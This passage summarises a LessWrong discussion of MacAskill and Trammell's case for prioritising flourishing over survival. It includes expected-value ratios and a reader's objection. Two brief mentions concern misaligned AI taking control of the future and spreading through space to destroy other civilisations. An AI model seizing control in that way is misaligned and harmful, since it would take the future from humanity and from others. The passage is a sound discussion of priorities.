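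In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill acknowledged that his argument gets a lot weaker as existential risk rises. If surviving futures achieve 10% of their potential value, improving them still has more to gain than guaranteeing survival unless existential risk is above 90%. At 50% risk, it has nine times as much to gain, compared with 36 times at 20% risk. One reader argued that the model leaves out the harm a misaligned system could do by spreading through space and destroying other civilisations as well as ours.

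MacAskill and Trammell also consider how neglected and how solvable each problem is, and conclude only that improving the futures in which we survive is comparable in priority to making sure we survive. That is a much weaker conclusion than 36 to 1. The two goals aren't fully separate, because people can't improve a future that misaligned AI controls, and preventing a takeover is worth more if people then use the future well.
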